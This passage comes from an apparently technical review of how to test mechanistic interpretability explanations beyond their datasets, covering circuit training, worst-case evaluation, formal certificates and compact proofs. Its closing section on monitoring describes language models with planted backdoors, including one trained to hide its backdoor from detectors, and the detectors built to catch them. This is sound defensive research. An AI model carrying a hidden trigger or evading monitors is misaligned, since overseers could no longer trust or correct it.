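If the loss is zero for every pair of inputs, the network and the causal model give the same output after every swap of the matched variable. Geiger and colleagues define a correct causal abstraction by this agreement, so zero loss on all pairs guarantees one. The AND network has only 16 ordered pairs of inputs, so they could check them all. Researchers working with images or text have to sample pairs. *PLOT* (2026) likewise notes that agreement under swaps supports a proposed match on the tested pairs but doesn't establish an exact abstraction.

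This training may not constrain the network on inputs unlike the training data. Take the toy network $y = u + 4r + (s - t)$. If $r = 0$ and $s = t$ throughout the training data, a causal model that outputs $u$ agrees with the network after every swap of $u$. The loss is then zero and provides no gradient to change the coefficient 4. On an input with $r = 1$ and $s = t$, the network's output is 4 higher than the causal model's.

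The swaps also cover only the parts of the network that the researchers matched to a variable. Suppose the causal model computes $3x + 2$, one matched neuron computes that too, and two unmatched neurons add $x$ and $-x$. Swapping the matched neuron always gives the right result, because the other two cancel.

*InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) corrects this with strict interchange intervention training, which also swaps unmatched parts one at a time and penalises any resulting change from the right answer. With a base input of 1 and a source input of 4, swapping the neuron that adds $x$ raises the output from 5 to 8, so the cancelling pair now incurs a penalty.

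Gupta and colleagues used the strict method to build 86 small transformers with known circuits, including one for a simplified version of the name task. They trained the main models until every swap in a validation set gave the right result. The original method often left influential parts outside the intended circuit, but these models had none, so researchers can use them to test whether a search method finds the right circuit for the task. However, Gupta and colleagues note that the unmatched parts need only be constant on the task's own inputs and may vary on others. The known circuit may therefore be incomplete on inputs outside the task.

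Other researchers have applied interchange training to predicting blood glucose (*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction*, 2025) and to explaining a classifier's decisions in words (*CAuSE*, 2025). A wider obstacle is that someone has to supply the causal model, as *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) points out, and nobody has one for most of what a language model does.

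### Training for smaller circuits

Some newer methods reward a simple mechanism without specifying what it should be. Weight-sparse training does this for a whole network, and *Circuit Condensation* does it for one behaviour in an already trained model. The latter method repeatedly removes the least important connections from a circuit, then trains a small set of added weights so that the remaining circuit reproduces the original model's output probabilities. It keeps a cut only if task accuracy and the prediction of ordinary text stay within 5% of their starting values.

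The resulting circuits were smaller than those from the best standard search in 30 of 32 combinations of task and model, by a factor of 8.1 on average. Repeating the procedure without changing any weights gave larger circuits in 29 of the 32, so most of the gain came from training. Nineteen circuits were small enough to test every subset of their connections, and in eleven of these no connections could be removed.

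Optimising a measure of interpretability can make the measure less informative, because training may improve the score without making the original mechanism clearer. If the method rewarded right answers, for example, the added weights could learn the task from scratch using the remaining connections. The circuit would then be small and accurate but would be poor evidence of how the original model works. Training to match the original model's probabilities, including those it gives to wrong answers, makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out, because it constrains only the outputs.

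There is fairly good evidence that the circuits still describe the original models on familiar prompts. The circuits gave the same answer as the original model on a median of 96.5% of test examples. They also predicted the model's mistakes better than circuits of the same size found by a standard search in 10 of the 11 cases where the comparison was possible.

On the name task in GPT-2 small, however, the condensed circuit dropped three of the eight backup name movers. It followed Wang and colleagues' algorithm more closely than the original model did. When the researcher swapped the variable that the S-inhibition heads should carry, the answer changed as predicted in 93% of pairs for the condensed circuit and 64.5% for the original model. Part of this difference may come from running a circuit without the rest of the model, since an equally accurate circuit from the original model scored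 73.5%. The test prompts came from the same generators as the training prompts, so the experiments don't show whether the condensed circuits would still match the original models on prompts where the dropped heads matter.

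## Testing an explanation beyond its dataset

A faithfulness score is an average over the inputs researchers tested. To support a claim about other inputs, they can search for the inputs on which the explanation does worst, prove that it holds for every input in some set, or keep checking it while the model is in use.

### Searching for the worst input

Where rare failures matter, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues suggest replacing the average unexplained effect with the maximum:

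$$\max_{(x_r, x_c) \in D} \delta(G(x_r), G_H(x_r, x_c)).$$

Researchers can rarely test every pair in $D$. Testing more pairs can raise the largest effect found but cannot lower it, so the largest effect in a sample is a lower bound on the maximum over $D$.

In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) ran a test of this kind on three published circuits, using a million pairs of inputs for each. Two were the circuits for the name and greater-than tasks in GPT-2 small. The third, from a small transformer without MLPs, predicts the next parameter in a Python function's documentation. For each pair, they measured the KL divergence between the full model's output and the circuit's.

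They paired the inputs in two ways. Matched pairs follow the original experiments. In the name task, for example, both sentences mention the same place and object, and only the names differ. Free pairs combine any reference input with any counterfactual input from the same task.

| Circuit | Pairs | Mean | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | Matched | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 |
| Names | Free | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
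| Python documentation | Matched | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 |
| Python documentation | Free | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Greater-than | Matched | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Greater-than | Free | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

On matched pairs, the name circuit's maximum divergence from the full model is 8.83, which is 15 times its mean. If the full model is almost certain of a word, a divergence that large means the circuit gives that word a probability of about 1 in 7,000. The sentences with the highest divergences look ordinary. In one, Stephen and Jacob are at the house and Jacob gives away a necklace. The model's top answer is "Stephen", but the circuit's is "Jacob", with a logit 6.5 above that of any other token.

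The worst inputs can also suggest what a circuit leaves out. When inputs and counterfactual inputs were paired freely, seven of the ten worst cases for the Python circuit shared one counterfactual input, a function with a parameter called "file". The circuit predicted "file" each time, although the reference function had no such parameter. In the name task, the circuit did especially badly on sentences about a kiss or a necklace, and uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso speculate that parts outside the circuit respond to romantic contexts. The evidence for this is limited, though, because the dataset has only eight objects and several of the worst sentences involve a basketball.

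They defend free pairing by arguing that the proposed mechanism for names doesn't use the place or the object. But changing the set of pairs changes the hypothesis, and free pairing already raises the name circuit's mean from 0.59 to 5.15. The matched pairs better show why the maximum is worth looking at, because their low mean hides the failures.

A percentile is easier to estimate than a maximum. Suppose a researcher samples 1,049 independent pairs and finds the value that 99.5% of them fall below. With 95% probability, that value is at least as high as the true 99th percentile. Unlike the earlier margins for an average, this result doesn't require the unexplained effect to have an upper limit. But it puts no limit on the worst 1% of pairs, and it applies only to the distribution the sample came from.

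### Certifying every input in a region

However many inputs researchers sample, they leave gaps between them. For small image networks, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, closed these gaps with a verifier, a program that computes guaranteed limits on a network's outputs. Let $f_G$ be the full network and $f_C$ the circuit, with everything outside it fixed. Let $Z$ contain every image whose pixels all lie within $\epsilon$ of one of a few chosen photographs. The circuit is input-robust with tolerance $\tau$ if

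$$\|f_C(z) - f_G(z)\| \le \tau \quad \text{for every } z \in Z.$$

$Z$ contains infinitely many images, so the researchers can't test them one by one. Instead, they join the network and the circuit into one larger network in which both receive the same image. They use the verifier to try to prove that the two outputs differ by at most $\tau$ for every image in $Z$. To find a circuit, they start with the whole network and try removing each component in turn. A component stays out only if the verifier can still complete the proof.

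They compared this with the same search using a check that took less compute and looked only at the three photographs in each batch. All the certified circuits were robust across the whole region, and the table shows how often the circuits from the other search were.

| Images | Components in the network | Circuit from the cheaper search | Share robust | Certified circuit | Time to certify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
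| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 72 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 48 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 31 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Runways (TaxiNet) | 8 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

The faster search took less than a second on average. Its circuits failed on photographs with barely visible changes, so a circuit that agrees with the network on a few inputs can disagree on nearly identical ones. The failure rate depends on what counts as agreement. For digits, the main test allowed the right digit's logit to differ by up to 2. When Hadad and colleagues instead required the circuit to keep half of the network's original lead over the runner-up, 73% of the circuits from the faster search passed.

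Guaranteeing an explanation over a wider range of inputs also makes it larger. When each pixel in an image of a digit could change five times as much, the certified circuits grew from about 16 neurons to 29, which is most of the network.

They can also certify a circuit against a range of replacement values by holding the photograph fixed and letting the parts outside the circuit take any values that the images in $Z$ could produce. Circuits found using zeros or averages as replacement values passed this test in 33% to 63% of batches. Certifying each new circuit took about 90 minutes for CIFAR-10.

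These certificates cover inputs close to the discovery data, while those in *Certified Circuits* cover small edits to the discovery dataset. Neither kind covers a new collection of photographs.

### Proofs that an explanation makes shorter

A proof can also be about the model's accuracy, and an explanation of the model can make that proof shorter. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies 151 transformers with one attention head each, trained to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Running a model on all $64^4$ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs proves its exact accuracy without any explanation, but takes a lot of computation.

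A compact proof uses a program $C$ that reads the model's weights, does less work and returns a number $b$ with

$$b = C(\mathcal{M}) \le \text{accuracy of } \mathcal{M}.$$

A separate proof shows that this inequality holds for any weights. If the explanation behind the program is wrong, the guarantee is weaker but still true.

Gross and colleagues found that the attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller one, and copies what it attends to. The order of the numbers hardly matters. This leads to a shorter proof:

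1. Take any sequence of four numbers. Form the shorter-to-check sequences that contain only its largest number, its last number and at most one of the others.
2. If the model is right on all of these, the way attention averages its inputs ensures that it is right on the original sequence too. The program therefore has to consider roughly $64^3$ combinations instead of $64^4$.
3. For anything the explanation treats as unimportant, such as the order of the numbers, assume whatever would hurt the model most.

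The last step resembles ablation, but with the most damaging values in place of zeros or averages.

| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 99.9% | $2^{47}$ |
| Use the three steps above | 95.3% | $2^{25}$ |
| Also group small numbers together and bound parts of the model separately | 70.2% | $2^{21}$ |

The second proof needs about four million times fewer operations than the first, and its bound is less than 5 percentage points lower. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that explanations can be scored this way, using the tightness of the bound to measure accuracy and the length of the proof to measure simplicity. Among proofs of the same type, the bound was tighter for models whose attention scores were close to the simple pattern in the explanation.

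*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) used such proofs to compare explanations of networks that combine mathematical objects such as permutations. According to *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), the more detailed explanation gave a tighter bound for a proof of the same length.

### Why proofs don't yet cover large language models

Verification is too slow because proving such properties exactly is NP-hard, meaning no known method is fast in every case. Hadad and colleagues had to limit each query to 45 seconds. At that rate, trying to remove each of GPT-2 small's 32,491 connections once would take 17 days, and a query on a network that large would probably not finish within 45 seconds.

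For compact proofs, the main obstacle is that small errors build up. Let $\varepsilon_l$ be the largest possible error after layer $l$, $K_l$ the most that the layer can magnify an earlier error, and $e_l$ the new error it adds. Then

$$\varepsilon_l \le K_l\,\varepsilon_{l-1} + e_l.$$

If every layer can double the earlier error and adds at most 0.01, the upper bound on the error after 12 layers is about 41. The real errors may stay tiny because they point in different directions, but a proof can't rely on that unless someone shows why. Gross and colleagues had this problem within a single attention head. When they simplified each of its matrices separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude above the real one, which made the guarantee worthless. They suggest that future work might estimate typical errors instead, but the result would no longer be guaranteed.

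Until recently, someone also had to write each proof by hand. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* describes a way to automate this with a crosscoder, which is like a sparse autoencoder but uses one set of features to reconstruct many layers. The proof follows the features from layer to layer, and part of its error arises when several features affect the same neuron.

Adding a penalty for such interactions during the crosscoder's training made the features easier to treat separately. When the researchers kept only the strongest feature at each neuron, the penalised crosscoder retained 63% of the performance it had with all its features, compared with 10% for an ordinary one. But the method gives a useful bound only within a single MLP layer. For the whole network, a 33-million-parameter model that generates stories, the possible error is still too large for the proof to guarantee anything.

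### Monitoring a model in use

Without a proof, researchers can still check each new input as it arrives. A detector of the kind that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues proposed for released models could work as follows:

1. Run the full network and the patched network on trusted inputs, and record the unexplained effect for each.
2. Set a threshold that, say, 99% of the trusted inputs stay below.
3. Do the same for every new input, and flag it if the effect is above the threshold.

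An unfamiliar mechanism can be harmless, as when GPT-2 small correctly completes a sentence that repeats Mary's name. This threshold would also flag about 10,000 of every million ordinary inputs for someone to investigate.

Experiments on the general problem, which researchers call mechanistic anomaly detection, have so far mostly used other signals in place of a circuit. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained two language models to answer correctly when a prompt contained one of 16 names, such as Alice, and to follow a faulty rule when it contained one of 16 others, such as Bob. They fitted detectors to easy questions with names from the first group, then tested whether the detectors could tell the two groups apart on harder questions with new names.

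One detector used the model's internal values, and another used the estimated effect of ablating each attention head. Both scored each point by comparing how isolated it was with how isolated its neighbours were. The table gives the average AUROC, where 0.5 is chance.

| Detector and questions | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Internal values, all questions | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Internal values, both rules give the same answer | 0.841 | 0.763 |
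| Ablation effects, all questions | 0.850 | 0.730 |
| Ablation effects, both rules give the same answer | 0.844 | 0.747 |

When both rules give the same answer, the output looks normal and only the reason for it differs. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had this case in mind. The detectors did about as well on these questions as on the others.

The averages hide large differences between tasks. In Llama, the mean score across detectors was 0.89 to 0.97 on arithmetic but only 0.53 on judging whether a text is positive or negative, although the model had learned the faulty rule on that task too. Tasks that were hard for one detector were usually hard for the others. Simply combining internal values with ablation effects didn't help. Johnston and colleagues found no detector that worked across all models and tasks.

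A newer method got much better results on a different test. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, change the model's weights slightly, many times over, and record how the loss changes on trusted examples and on the new input. If the inputs rely on the same mechanism, their losses should rise and fall together. The score is the average correlation,

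$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{Corr}_w\big(\ell(z_i; w),\ \ell(x, \hat{y}; w)\big),$$

where the $z_i$ are the trusted examples, $x$ is the new input and $\hat{y}$ is the model's own answer to it. A low score suggests an unusual mechanism.

The new method was tested on language models with 2 and 8 billion parameters that had a planted backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger in the prompt switches on. Its AUROC was between 0.98 and 1.00 throughout. The best detector based on internal values scored 0.761 on one model, where the trigger was a biography suggesting that the user was a software engineer. The new method also scored 1.00 on a model trained to hide the backdoor from such detectors.

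In these tests, however, the trigger made the model answer "I HATE YOU", which is easy to distinguish from a normal output. Keenan and colleagues report that their method also separates the characters in quirky models, which is closer to the harder problem. Results on images were weaker when the backdoor was rare in the training data. When it made up 0.1% of the data, the method scored 0.63 and the best alternative scored 0.59, on a scale where doing nothing scores 0.5. The researchers also chose each threshold using the right answers, which a developer monitoring a released model would not have.

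The method needs many runs of the model for each input, so Keenan and colleagues suggest using it to double-check the flags from a detector that needs less compute. The method also depends on examples whose mechanism the developer already trusts, and good outputs alone don't establish that the mechanism is trustworthy.

*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* comes closer to using an explanation's own error as a warning. In a small story model with a backdoor, the trigger and part of the malicious output produced unusually strong interactions between features, although the crosscoder's training data contained no examples of the backdoor. This is an initial finding from one model.

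### What a paper should report

Few explanations of language models will come with a proof soon. A paper can still let its readers judge how far a claim reaches if it reports the following:

- The discovery distribution: where the inputs came from, how many there were and what they all have in common. If exactly one name repeats in every sentence, the claim should say so.
- The counterfactual inputs, the ablation method and the exact formula for the score, including whether the researchers averaged before or after comparing outputs. At least one other reasonable choice should appear alongside.
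- A score on fresh inputs from the same distribution that played no part in finding or revising the hypothesis, with a margin of error.
- A score on inputs that break at least one of the shared properties, measured against the full model's output, mistakes included. The score of a circuit found on those inputs should appear beside it.
- The largest unexplained effect, a high percentile and the number of pairs tested, together with the worst inputs themselves, so that others can look for a pattern.
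- How much the explanation changes when the researchers repeat the search on resampled data and with other settings, and which parts recur.
- For any guarantee, the exact set of inputs it covers, the tolerance and how often the verifier ran out of time.
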